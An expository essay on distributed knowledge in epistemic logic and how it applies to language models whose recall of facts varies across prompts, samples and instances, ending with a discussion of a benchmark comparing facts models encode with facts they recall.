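# Distributed knowledge as a model of AI capabilities spread across prompts, samples and instances

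## What distributed knowledge is

Distributed knowledge is a concept from epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies what agents know. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact when the information its members hold, put together, settles that fact, whether or not any single member knows it. The smallest case takes two lines:

- One agent knows p, and another knows that p implies q.
- Neither of them knows q.

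Suppose one agent has seen on the departure board that the 8:40 train is not running, but doesn't know who is lecturing. A second agent knows that the lecturer always takes the 8:40, but hasn't seen the board. Neither can tell whether the lecture will start late, but anyone with both pieces of information could work it out. Logicians say that the two agents have distributed knowledge that the lecture will start late.

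A language model may state one relevant fact under one prompt and a second fact only under another, or it may reach the right answer in only a few of many runs. Several copies working together may each hold part of what a task needs. Whether "distributed knowledge" describes such a model well depends on what the logical notion requires, most of which the informal phrase leaves out.

### Possible worlds

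The usual logical account defines knowledge in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, so it settles whether each statement under discussion is true. An agent with limited information cannot tell which of several worlds is the actual one, and it knows a statement when that statement is true in every world it cannot rule out. The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, gives the example of a man walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of the weather in London. San Francisco is sunny in every world he considers possible, but London is sunny in some of those worlds and rainy in others, so he knows the weather only in San Francisco. An agent knows more as it rules out more worlds. If a reliable source tells the man that London is sunny, he can rule out the worlds where it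 is raining there, and he then knows that too.

The formal version gives each agent i a relation R_i between worlds. The relation links world w to world v when the agent's information in w does not exclude v. Writing φ for any statement and K_i φ for "agent i knows φ", the definition is:

K_i φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v that R_i links to w.

For most of the book, R_i is an equivalence relation. Every world links to itself, links run in both directions, and if u links to v and v links to w, then u links to w. These properties follow whenever an agent's information alone determines which worlds it considers possible, because "having the same information in w as in v" has all three. Since every world links to itself, an agent never rules out the actual world, so whatever it knows is true. The framework therefore allows an agent to be ignorant but not wrong, which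 is a strong idealisation.

A card game from the same textbook illustrates the relations and how a group can combine them. A deck has three cards, A, B and C. Two agents get one card each and the third lies face down, so there are six possible worlds, one for each deal. Suppose agent 1 holds A and agent 2 holds B. Agent 1 cannot rule out (A, B) or (A, C), where the first letter is agent 1's card and the second is agent 2's. Agent 2 cannot rule out (A, B) or (C, B). Neither knows which card is on the table. But only (A, B) appears on both lists, so by combining what they know, the agents could work out that the face-down card is C.

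### From one agent to a group

What would it mean for a whole group to know something? Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, answered that several readings are reasonable and that the right one depends on the application. For a group G they define, among others:

- E_G φ, "everybody knows φ": each member of G knows φ.
- S_G φ, "somebody knows φ": at least one member of G knows φ.
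- D_G φ, "G has distributed knowledge of φ": φ is true in every world that no member of G can rule out.

They also define common knowledge, which is much stronger than any of these. It means that everybody knows φ, everybody knows that everybody knows φ, and so on without end.

The first two definitions only count heads. The third needs a relation of its own. Let R_G be the intersection of the members' relations, so that R_G links w to v only when R_i links them for every member i of G. Then:

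D_G φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v that R_G links to w.

The definition uses an intersection because a group can tell two worlds apart if at least one of its members can. Halpern and Moses give an equivalent formulation that is perhaps easier to remember. A group has distributed knowledge of exactly what a single agent would know if that agent had the group's "joint view", which combines everything the members have observed. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, call the intersection definition the most common one, though a rival definition counts only what follows from statements the members know and could tell one another.

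### The opening case, worked through

Two statements, p and q, give four possible worlds. The symbol ¬ means "not", so p¬q is the world where p is true and q is false. Suppose agent 1 finds out whether p is true, and agent 2 finds out whether "p implies q" is true. In logic, "p implies q" is false only in the world p¬q. This determines both agents' relations, and therefore their intersection.

| Actual world | Agent 1 cannot rule out | Agent 2 cannot rule out | Neither can rule out |
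|---|---|---|---|
| pq | pq, p¬q | pq, ¬pq, ¬p¬q | pq |
| p¬q | pq, p¬q | p¬q | p¬q |
| ¬pq | ¬pq, ¬p¬q | pq, ¬pq, ¬p¬q | ¬pq, ¬p¬q |
| ¬p¬q | ¬pq, ¬p¬q | pq, ¬pq, ¬p¬q | ¬pq, ¬p¬q |

The first row is the case that opened the section. Neither agent knows q, because agent 1 considers p¬q possible and agent 2 considers ¬p¬q possible. So S_G q and E_G q both fail. D_G q holds because pq is the only world that both agents consider possible, and q is true there.

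In the second row agent 2 has learned that the implication is false. This is possible only if p is true and q is false, so agent 2 already knows both values and gains nothing from agent 1. In the last two rows p is false, which makes the implication true whether or not q is true. Neither agent has any information about q, and combining what they know doesn't settle it. The same two agents, with the same sources of information, can have distributed knowledge of q in one situation and lack it in another.

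The table also shows how the group notions line up. If everybody in a group knows φ then somebody does, since a group has at least one member. If somebody knows φ then the group has distributed knowledge of it: φ is true throughout that member's list of worlds, and the group's list contains nothing that the member's list lacks. And if the group has distributed knowledge of φ then φ is true, because nobody ever crosses the actual world off. In symbols, with each arrow read as "implies":

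E_G φ → S_G φ → D_G φ → φ

None of the implications holds in reverse. When pq is the actual world, agent 1 knows p but agent 2 does not, so S_G p is true and E_G p is false. At the same world, D_G q is true but S_G q is false. When ¬pq is the actual world, q is true but the group does not have distributed knowledge of it.

How much the levels differ depends on how information is spread over the group. Halpern and Moses point out that if several processors all read one common memory, and know only what they can learn from it, the levels above truth collapse into one. Each processor knows whatever any other knows, so pooling their knowledge adds nothing. When each processor has its own memory and a network connects them, the levels are distinct.

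### Two misleading glosses

One finds a group's distributed knowledge by putting the members' knowledge together and then drawing the logical consequences, as Baltag and Smets (2025) describe it in *Comparing Knowledge*. People often call it the union, or the sum, of what the members know, but taken literally that union is only S_G, the list of statements that at least one member knows. In the opening case, S_G contains p and "p implies q" but not q, which follows from them. As Liang and Wáng (2024) write in *Field Knowledge as a Dual to Distributed Knowledge*, distributed knowledge "is not merely the union of what each knows".

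Their example shows how much the second step can add. A closed box contains a penny and a quarter. Someone tells Alice which side of the penny faces up, tells Bob the same about the quarter, and tells Charles only whether the two coins match. Suppose both coins show heads. Alice cannot rule out heads-heads or heads-tails (penny first), and Charles cannot rule out heads-heads or tails-tails, so neither knows which side of the quarter faces up. Only heads-heads fits what both were told, so together they know that the quarter shows heads. Any two of the three can work out the state of the box, which makes the third person's information redundant, but no one can do it alone.

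The word "union" may also mislead because pooling the members' information means intersecting their sets of possible worlds. Adding information rules out worlds, so a group with more information has fewer possibilities left open. The operations are reversed for E_G. The statements everybody knows are the intersection of what the members know, and Liang and Wáng note that the corresponding relation between worlds is the union of the members' relations.

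The second gloss is that distributed knowledge is what the members would know after talking to each other. This causes few problems for plain facts like the weather or the state of a coin. But Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, show that it fails for statements about the members' own ignorance. One example is "p is true and agent 2 does not know p". In the first row of the table, the only world left after pooling is pq, where p is true and agent 2 does not know it, so the group has distributed knowledge of the whole statement. Yet agent 2 could never come to know the statement, because that would require knowing p, which would make the second half false. If agent 1 tells agent 2 that p is true, the statement stops being true.

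D_G therefore describes the situation before the members exchanged any information. Ågotnes and Wáng do not consider this a defect. They suggest thinking of distributed knowledge as the knowledge of a third party, outside the group, who somehow has access to what all the members know. On that reading, the members don't have to exchange anything.

### The axioms

A few principles determine how D_G behaves. In the table, G and H are groups, i is a single agent, and "G ⊆ H" means that every member of G is also a member of H.

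| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | D_G φ → φ | Whatever a group has distributed knowledge of is true. |
| Closure under deduction | D_G φ ∧ D_G(φ → ψ) → D_G ψ | If a group has distributed knowledge of φ and of "φ implies ψ", it has distributed knowledge of ψ. |
| Larger groups | D_G φ → D_H φ, if G ⊆ H | New members never reduce what a group has distributed knowledge of. |
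| Single member | D_{i} φ ↔ K_i φ | The distributed knowledge of a group of one is what its member knows. |
| Negative introspection | ¬D_G φ → D_G ¬D_G φ | If a group lacks distributed knowledge of φ, it has distributed knowledge that it lacks it. |

Ågotnes and Wáng list these five and state that, together with the standard axioms and rules for individual knowledge, they form a complete system, so every formula true in all models of this kind has a proof in it. Baltag and Smets (2021), in *Learning What Others Know*, treat individual knowledge as the single-member case of D_G, so one operator covers both agents and groups.

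These principles prove the opening case without using worlds. Agent 1 knows p, so by the single-member principle the group consisting of agent 1 alone has distributed knowledge of p. By the larger-groups principle, so does the pair. Agent 2 knows "p implies q", so the pair has distributed knowledge of that too, by the same two principles. Closure under deduction then gives D_G q.

S_G ("somebody in G knows") is not closed under known implication. One person may know p and another may know that p implies q, without anybody in G knowing q. E_G ("everybody in G knows") is closed in this way, since a person who knows both premises can draw the conclusion. S_G does not cover conclusions that need premises known only by different people, which is more or less the reason for having D_G as well.

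The larger-groups principle holds because a new member can only remove worlds from the group's list. The truth principle ensures that no member rules out the actual world, so the list is never empty, however many members join. If agents have false beliefs, however, a group of them can rule out every world.

Negative introspection, which follows from taking the relations to be equivalence relations, is the hardest of the five to accept as a description of anything real. It makes sense for the imaginary agent with the joint view, who has surveyed all the information and can see that the question is still open. Ordinary members of the group usually can't see that. In the train example, neither agent can tell from its own information whether the other holds the missing piece.

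### Where the notion comes from

Philosophers had already wondered whether there can be knowledge without a knower. Risto Hilpinen's *Remarks on Personal and Impersonal Knowledge* (1976) starts from Bernard Williams's remark that if p is known, "then somebody must surely know it". Williams called this an apparent platitude and pointed out that its consequences are strongly counter-intuitive. In the later notation, it means that a group G knows p only if S_G p holds.

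According to the historical notes in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Georg Henrik von Wright seems to have been the first to suggest a formal logic of knowledge, in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on it in 1962. David Lewis introduced the concept of common knowledge in a 1969 study of conventions, and Robert Aumann's 1976 paper brought knowledge and common knowledge to the attention of economists.

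The concept of distributed knowledge comes from Halpern and Moses, who presented a first version of their paper on computer networks at a conference in 1984. Engineers who design these networks constantly reason in terms of knowledge (once the sender has the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet arrived), but their proofs left this reasoning out, and Halpern and Moses wanted to make it exact. One of their examples is deadlock, where processes are stuck because each is waiting for another. The machines together have enough information to detect the deadlock, even if no single machine does. A deadlock detection program gathers this information until some machine knows that there is a deadlock. In the terms used here, the program turns distributed knowledge into S_G, a step that Halpern and Moses call "fact discovery".

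Halpern and Moses first called the notion "implicit knowledge", and the name was used for some years, including in the title of Fagin and Vardi's *Knowledge and Implicit Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1986). Other researchers were using the same phrase for something else, so Halpern and Moses switched to "distributed knowledge", which Jan Pachl had suggested. Galimullin and Kuijer still find the notion called "group knowledge", "collective knowledge" and "implicit knowledge" in the literature.

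The definition comes from network engineering, which explains why an agent can know something without being aware of it or doing any computation to obtain it. For Halpern and Moses, the agents are processors and the possible worlds are moments in the possible runs of the system. A processor knows whatever is true at all the moments when its view would be the same. Halpern and Moses say this is one choice among several, and that one could instead credit a processor only with facts that appear explicitly in its database. They add that if knowledge is supposed to match what a processor can actually do, the definition often has to take its computing power into account.

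Distributed knowledge inherits all of this. D_G φ requires only that the group's members have the information between them, not that anyone, inside the group or outside it, be able to combine it and draw the conclusion. Someone who has read a 600-digit number counts as knowing its prime factors, because the number has the same factors in every possible world. Two people who have each read a different half of the digits have distributed knowledge of the factors, even if no computer could find them in a century.

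## Treating prompts, samples and instances as members of a group

Applying this logic to a language model first requires deciding what the members of the group are. A language model is a program that continues a text. Training fixes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it continues any text. Its operators can then run any number of copies, called instances, all with the same weights. An instance's context is the text it is continuing, including whatever it has written so far.

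Three things could reasonably play the part of a member.

| Member | What differs between members | A member's information | A member knows φ when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model under one prompt | The wording of the question or instruction | What the prompt brings out of the weights | φ is true and the model reliably states it under that prompt |
| One sample from a fixed prompt | The random choices made during generation | The weights and the prompt | The weights and the prompt settle φ |
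| One instance with its own context | Documents, messages and search results | The weights and the context | The weights and the context settle φ |

Each prompt can be treated as a member of the group. For example, a model asked for a short life of Handel might state that he was born in Halle. Asked for a list of German cities by state, it might place Halle in Saxony-Anhalt. But it might still name the wrong state when asked which present-day German state Handel came from. Experiments find that the facts a model recalls depend on the prompt. The possible worlds for a prompt are those where everything the model reliably states under that prompt, say in at least nine samples out of ten, is true. Under the biography prompt, the model "knows" whatever holds in all of that prompt's possible worlds, provided its reliable statements are actually true.

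Samples all come from the same prompt. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and the program running it draws one at random, so a hundred runs on the same algebra problem may give a hundred different attempts, four of them correct. Instances with separate contexts are closer to the group members logicians had in mind. Three copies of a model might each be given a different part of a patient's file, with no access to the other parts.

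### The argument from shared weights

Can a fact stored in the weights ever be distributed knowledge that only the group has? On the standard definition it seems not. The following argument for that answer is a piece of reasoning, not a published result. It has three premises:

- An instance's state consists of its weights and its context.
- An instance knows whatever its state settles, meaning whatever is true in every world where it would be in the same state.
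- All the instances have the same weights.

Let R_W link two worlds when the weights are the same in both, and let C_i link them when instance i has the same context in both. An instance cannot tell two worlds apart when both its weights and its context match, so

R_i = R_W ∩ C_i

and for a group of n instances

R_G = R_W ∩ C_1 ∩ … ∩ C_n.

Suppose the weights settle φ, so that φ is true at every world R_W links to the actual one. For each instance i, R_i links to no worlds beyond those, so i knows φ whatever its context contains. E_G φ is therefore true, and pooling adds nothing. So if a group has distributed knowledge of something that some member doesn't know, at least part of the information must come from the contexts.

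Instances that share weights resemble the processors described by Halpern and Moses that all read one common memory, except that each instance also has private information. Suppose the weights encode the rule that taking warfarin with aspirin raises the risk of serious bleeding. One instance reads a pharmacy record that shows a prescription for warfarin, and another reads a doctor's note that the same patient takes aspirin every day. Both instances know the rule, but neither knows that the patient is taking both drugs. Together they have distributed knowledge that the patient is taking a dangerous combination. The standard model fits this case about as well as it fits computers on a network.

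In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026) use epistemic logic to model language-model agents that each start with one secret and share all the secrets they know in pairwise calls, a set-up logicians call gossip. The possible worlds are histories of calls, and an agent cannot distinguish two histories that gave it the same observations. The agent gives each history a positive weight, which yields probabilities, and it knows a statement when the statement has probability one. A language model proposes actions, and a separate symbolic component, the Guard, checks each proposal against an exact record of who has learned what. For example, if agents a and b may call each other only while a does not know b's secret, the Guard permits their first call and refuses a second.

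Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing the weights on histories never changes a Guard decision that depends only on knowledge, as long as the weights remain positive. This is because a statement has probability one exactly when it is true in every history the agent considers possible. Their architecture is a specification, not a working system, so it gives no evidence about how real models behave. It also places the knowledge in the symbolic record, so it does not address what a model's trained weights contain.

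### How far the argument holds

The argument still holds if the weights are treated as fixed background, the same in every world under consideration, instead of as part of the instance's state. Something that never varies cannot rule any world out. If the modeller has already excluded the worlds where Canberra is not the capital of Australia, every instance knows that it is the capital. If the modeller has left those worlds in, the weights give neither the instances nor the group any way to exclude them. In both cases, the fact isn't spread unevenly over the instances.

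One could also question whether the weights settle any facts about the world. Training would have produced the same weights if the same text about Canberra had been false. Strictly, the weights settle facts about the training text, and they settle facts about Australia only if the modeller excludes worlds where the text misleads. A medical record needs a similar assumption. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, found that the properties of a machine's knowledge "depend crucially, and in subtle ways" on what one assumes about the system. Stricter assumptions reduce what each instance knows from its weights, but they do so equally for all instances, so the conclusion still holds.

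The remaining premise is that an instance knows everything that follows from its state. As with Halpern and Moses's processors, knowing in this sense takes no computation, so a model with Handel's birthplace stored in its weights knows it even while answering a question about plumbing. This is right in one sense, since the information is in the model, but it doesn't help predict the model's answers.

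So the argument seems sound, but it shows that the standard notion of knowledge cannot represent how stored facts differ between prompts. Representing those differences requires a notion limited by access, in which a member knows only what it can use for the task.

### Why another sample is not another witness

Samples from one prompt differ even less than instances do. They share the same weights and prompt, and their only other input is a series of random draws, which are unrelated to the capital of Australia or anything else the question is about. Every sample therefore has the same information about the world, in the sense of the argument above, so S_G, E_G and D_G coincide for facts about the world.

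Information theory gives another way to put this. Let X be the fact in question, W the weights, c the prompt and Y_1, …, Y_k the samples. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Because the random draws are independent of X, the weights and the prompt, the standard data-processing inequality gives

I(X; Y_1, …, Y_k) ≤ I(X; W, c).

Drawing more samples adds computation but no evidence about the world, so the samples cannot reveal more about X than the weights and the prompt already contain. If four attempts out of a hundred solve the algebra problem, only those four carried out the calculation successfully. A possible-worlds model cannot distinguish them from the failed attempts, because the solution, like the factors of the 600-digit number, is the same in every world.

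Seeing a model repeat an answer twenty times can make a person more confident in it because they cannot read the weights. Each sample gives them new evidence about what the weights already contain and so, if the training text was reliable, about the world.

The argument also no longer applies once a run gets information from outside. If one run searches the web and another opens a file, they have different contexts, so they belong in the same category as instances that read different documents.

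### One agent with several frames of mind

The standard model therefore suits instances with separate documents, but it has little to offer for samples. Prompts need a different logic, and one developed for people and other limited reasoners fits them fairly well. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985; full version 1988) treats a single agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs, and allows the clusters to contradict one another. *Reasoning About Knowledge* gives the example of a politician who in one frame of mind believes in a balanced budget and in another believes that spending must rise sharply.

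In the standard logic, agent i at world s has one set of worlds it considers possible. In a local-reasoning structure it has a collection of such sets,

C_i(s) = {T_1, …, T_k},

with one set for each frame of mind. This allows three notions of belief:

- **Belief in some frame:** there is a T in C_i(s) such that φ is true at every world in T.
- **Belief in every frame:** for each T in C_i(s), φ is true at every world in T.
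- **Implicit belief:** φ is true at every world in the intersection T_1 ∩ … ∩ T_k.

*A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief* (Wansing, 1990) restates the definitions of implicit belief and of belief in some frame, which Fagin and Halpern call explicit belief. The textbook mentions belief in every frame as a stronger alternative and leaves pooling the frames to an exercise.

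If each frame of mind is the model under one prompt, the three notions correspond to the three kinds of group knowledge. In the Handel example, let p be "Handel was born in Halle" and q be "Halle is in Saxony-Anhalt". The biography prompt leaves only the worlds where p is true, and the geography prompt leaves only those where q is true.

| Over frames of mind | Over a group | Over prompts | In the example |
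|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in some frame | S_G | What the answers under at least one prompt settle | p, and also q |
| Belief in every frame | E_G | What the answers under each prompt settle | "p or q" |
| Implicit belief | D_G | What all the answers settle when pooled | Handel was born in what is now Saxony-Anhalt |

The conditions are the same as before, except that the set T_j replaces the set of worlds that member j cannot rule out. *Somebody Knows* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2021) shows that, for an agent with at most n frames of mind, believing something in at least one frame has the same logic as S_G for a group of n agents.

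They also prove a law about S_G. If a group has n members and each of n + 1 statements is known by at least one member, then some member knows at least two of the statements, because there are more statements than members. For example, if two prompts together elicit three facts, one prompt must elicit at least two of them. The number of prompts therefore limits how finely the model's recalled facts can be split up. There is no such limit if every fact might need its own prompt.

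Fagin and Halpern's logic has features that suit language models. It describes belief, so a frame may exclude the actual world and include false beliefs. Requiring every frame to include the actual world restores the principle that whatever the agent knows is true. Two frames may also contradict each other even if each is consistent. Their intersection is then empty, which makes every statement an implicit belief, so this definition alone isn't enough for pooling contradictory answers.

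An agent may also believe p in one frame and "p implies q" in another without believing q in any. According to the textbook, this cannot happen if there is always a frame in which the agent combines what it knows in the others. For a language model, a prompt that contains the earlier answers is somewhat like such a frame, although it is a new member of the group with more information in its context.

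The textbook also describes "narrow-minded" agents, which in each frame of mind assume that they have no other. Such an agent believes that it is consistent even when it isn't. A model answering one prompt is in a similar position if its context contains none of its answers to other prompts, so asking it whether those answers agree with this one probably reveals little.

Within a single frame, however, the agent still believes every logical consequence of what it believes there. No real model does. A different approach puts a filter on a single body of information. Burrieza and Fernández-Fernández (2015), in the *Bulletin of the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science*, define explicit knowledge as what an agent's information settles and the agent is also aware of, and define a group's explicit distributed knowledge in the same way:

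D^e_G φ ↔ D_G φ ∧ A_G φ,

where A_G φ means that the group is aware of φ. This agrees well with the argument from shared weights, since all prompts could have the same information behind them and differ only in what they bring to the model's attention. But a filter on one consistent body of information can only leave things out. It cannot produce a model that affirms a statement under one prompt and denies it under another, and frames of mind can.

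### Fragmented minds

Philosophers have described ordinary people's beliefs in a similar way. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled having held three inconsistent beliefs about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He said his beliefs were broken into fragments, none containing all three, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. If his beliefs had formed one body closed under logic, the inconsistency would have meant that he believed everything.

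Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) ties beliefs to dispositions to act. A person may be disposed to act on one belief state in some contexts and on a separate one in others, and combining the two may take work. This explains how someone can learn from a deduction even though its conclusion adds nothing to the premises. Andy Egan, in *Seeing and Believing* (2008), argues that this fragmentation may be useful and isn't merely a result of limited brainpower. If some of a creature's ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, keeping the resulting beliefs separate may be better than letting an error spread through everything it believes.

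Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo's account in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021) fits the case of prompts most closely. They hold that explaining what a person does requires specifying both what information the person has and which purposes it is available for. Many English speakers cannot think of a word that ends in "mt", yet they agree at once that "dreamt" does. The information is available to them for checking the word but not for finding it. Elga and Rayo represent such a person with a table that pairs each purpose with the information available for it.

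For a language model, one side of the table would list prompts. The question "Does the model know where Handel was born?" then becomes "For which tasks is his birthplace available to the model?" The second question has an answer even when the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, and it doesn't assume that the model contains some number of smaller minds.

The account risks being empty, though, if every prompt gets its own fragment. The table then only records what the model wrote and can't be used to predict its response to the next prompt. Lewis's fragments were explanatory because each one guided him on many occasions. Similarly, the table becomes informative when the same fragment applies to a whole class of prompts, for instance if a fact is available whenever the question mentions the person and unavailable whenever it mentions only the place. Experiments would have to establish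 whether a given model's recall follows such patterns.

### Is a prompt an agent?

Epistemic logicians have long been willing to ascribe knowledge to inanimate things, so a prompt can count as a member of a group even though it is only text. *Reasoning About Knowledge* allows wires and message buffers as agents, and admits that this may seem strange. The justification is that describing a component as knowing things helps an engineer to analyse the system, and doing so implies nothing about the component's inner life.

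That reply only partly answers the complaint, because a wire's state changes with what happens elsewhere in the system, while a prompt is the same text whatever the world is like. The model's response to the prompt carries the information, so the member should be the model under a prompt, as in the table at the start. If we treat the members as the model's frames of mind, only the model needs to be an agent. Part of the complaint still holds, because these members cannot communicate with each other. Results about what a group would learn by communicating therefore apply to prompts only if a person or program carries the output from one into another.

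### Which prompts belong to the group?

The set of possible prompts is a more serious problem, because it has no natural boundary and the results depend on where one draws it. Adding members can only enlarge S_G and D_G and shrink E_G. If the group contains every possible prompt, E_G is close to empty, since the model answers some prompts with fiction or deliberate mistakes. D_G becomes useless as well. For any fact, one prompt can state it and instruct the model to repeat it, and another can do the same with its denial. Together they rule out every world. A claim about a model's distributed knowledge is therefore indefinite unless it specifies the prompts.

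The best reply is to define the group by a rule. Logicians have studied such groups, which they call intensional. *Epistemic Logics of Structured Intensional Groups* (Bílková and Sedlár, 2023) points out that people routinely reason about groups such as "bot accounts" or "correct processes" without having a list of the members. A property determines who belongs, and different individuals may have it in different possible worlds. *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (Bílková, Christoff and Roy, 2021) adds distributed knowledge to a logic by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern that has operators for "someone named n knows" and "everyone named n knows".

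An evaluator might admit every question of under fifty words that doesn't give away the answer. Membership in the group then varies between worlds. The prompt "A friend tells me it's Canberra. What is the capital of Australia?" gives away the answer only if the capital is Canberra. If it were Sydney, the same prompt would suggest a wrong answer and would belong to the group. The logic with names can express this variation, unlike a fixed list of prompts. Because membership depends on the answer, evaluators who don't know the answer cannot always tell which prompts their own rule admits.

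A rule may also admit nothing. In an example from Bílková and colleagues, nobody is a troll, so it is true both that all trolls know a certain statement and that all trolls know its negation. "The model states the fact under every admissible prompt" is likewise true when no prompt is admissible, so the claim means little unless it is reported with the number of prompts tried.

Two evaluators with different rules for what belongs in the group may get different results for the same model without contradicting each other, because their claims concern different groups. But one rule can suit a purpose better than another. An evaluator who wants to know what the public will get from a model should admit the prompts the public is likely to write, while one worried about determined misuse should admit more.

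Once there is a rule, some claims about the group can be settled without trying every prompt it admits. A single prompt that reliably elicits a true statement establishes S_G. A few prompts whose true answers together imply a statement establish D_G for the whole group, because adding members that rule out only false possibilities cannot undo the implication. Failing to find such prompts proves much less, since the next one might succeed. One admissible prompt under which the model states neither the fact nor anything that implies it refutes E_G, while proving E_G requires success on every admissible prompt.

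## Facts a model recalls under some prompts and not others

A table of which facts are available under which prompts is useful only if recall follows some pattern. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) looks for one by asking 13 language models about the same facts in several ways. A model may answer wrongly because the fact is missing from its weights (the title's empty shelf) or because the weights hold the fact but the question fails to bring it out (the lost key).

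### Encoded facts and recalled facts

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

| Task | Questions | What the model gets | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1 | The Wikipedia passage, cut off just before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson |
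| Question in context | 1 | The same passage, then a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | 2 | A question about the bassist, in two phrasings, without the passage | Bobby Paterson |
| Reversed question | 2 | A question about which band Paterson formed, in two phrasings | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Each direct and reversed question with four options | As above |

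The answer to a direct question is whichever of the two names comes later in the passage, and the answer to a reversed question is the earlier one. Each model gave eight responses to every question. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded them, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. A question's grade, g(q), is the share of correct responses among those the grader could mark as correct or incorrect.

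Write C_f for the two prompts that contain the passage about fact f, and Q_f for the four ordinary questions without options. The definitions are then:

- **Encoded:** g(q) > 0.5 for at least one prompt q in C_f.
- **Recalled:** g(q) > 0.5 for every question q in Q_f. (Calderon and colleagues call such a fact "known".)

They tested recall both with and without thinking (intermediate text that the model writes before its answer). They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out a fact it had never stored.

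If each prompt is again a member of a group, with more than half the responses right as the test of knowing, then encoding is "somebody knows" over the prompts with the passage, and recall is "everybody knows" over the ordinary questions:

encoded ↔ S_{C_f} f  and  recalled ↔ E_{Q_f} f.

These are two different groups, so E_G for one does not imply S_G for the other. A model could answer all four questions and still fail on both passages. With thinking turned off, this happened for fewer than 0.5% of the facts in every model. Neither definition pools information, so WikiProfile does not measure distributed knowledge.

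### What the models stored and what they could produce

The table gives results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
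| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Most of these models' errors involved facts they had encoded but couldn't recall. The smallest Gemma model's errors were mostly on facts it hadn't encoded. Larger Gemma models had fewer errors of that kind, but more on facts they had encoded and couldn't recall.

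Models trained to think before answering used thinking to recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This is some evidence that the encoding test detects something real, because its results predict whether thinking will help.

The near-perfect encoding rates probably don't carry over to other kinds of facts, because the tested facts came from Wikipedia, a prominent source that developers are likely to include in training. Calderon and colleagues also had no access to the models' training text, so they inferred storage from behaviour. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, and counting how often each entity appears in it. On rare facts, classifiers that read the models' internal activations scored 84%, while the models'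 own answers scored 54%. The two scores measure different things, so the 30-point difference doesn't show how much the models encode but fail to recall, but it also suggests that they encode some facts they don't state.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, from the least visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. In the strongest models tested, storage explains little of the difference in recall between popular and rare facts, although earlier researchers mostly took errors about obscure subjects as a sign that models lacked the capacity to store them.

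The second pattern concerns direction. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot get from B back to A, a failure known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. It recalled about 65% in both directions, which is enough to work out the rest:

| Directions in which GPT-5 recalled the fact | Share of encoded facts |
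|---|---|
| Both | about 65% |
| Direct only | about 18% |
| Reversed only | about 9% |
| Neither | about 8% |

GPT-5 could produce about 92% of its encoded facts in at least one direction, without thinking and without the passage. The direction of a question helps predict whether the model will recall a fact, which is the kind of regularity that Elga and Rayo's account of fragmented minds needs. This is only a tendency, because for one encoded fact in eleven, GPT-5 answered the reversed questions correctly but not the direct ones.

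Calderon and colleagues argue that models do store the link in both directions. When they offered four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. This supports their reading, but options can also help a model rule out wrong answers. In the example above, one of the wrong options for Paterson's band is Friends Again, which the question names as a different band. A model could do well on such questions with a weaker association than it needs to produce the name.

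Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing phrasings close to Wikipedia's with more conversational ones, and found no significant difference in overall success rates after correcting for the number of tests. Wording may still affect which facts a model recalls, because two phrasings can have the same success rate while failing on different facts.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

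Encoding requires success on either of two prompts, while recall requires success on all four. This difference alone can produce a gap. Imagine a model that answers every prompt about every fact correctly with probability 0.7, so that no prompt is better than any other. The chance of at least five correct responses out of eight is about 0.81, which gives:

- encoded: 1 − (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 96% of facts
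- recalled: 0.81⁴ ≈ 42% of facts

WikiProfile would report a serious recall problem in a model with no lost keys.

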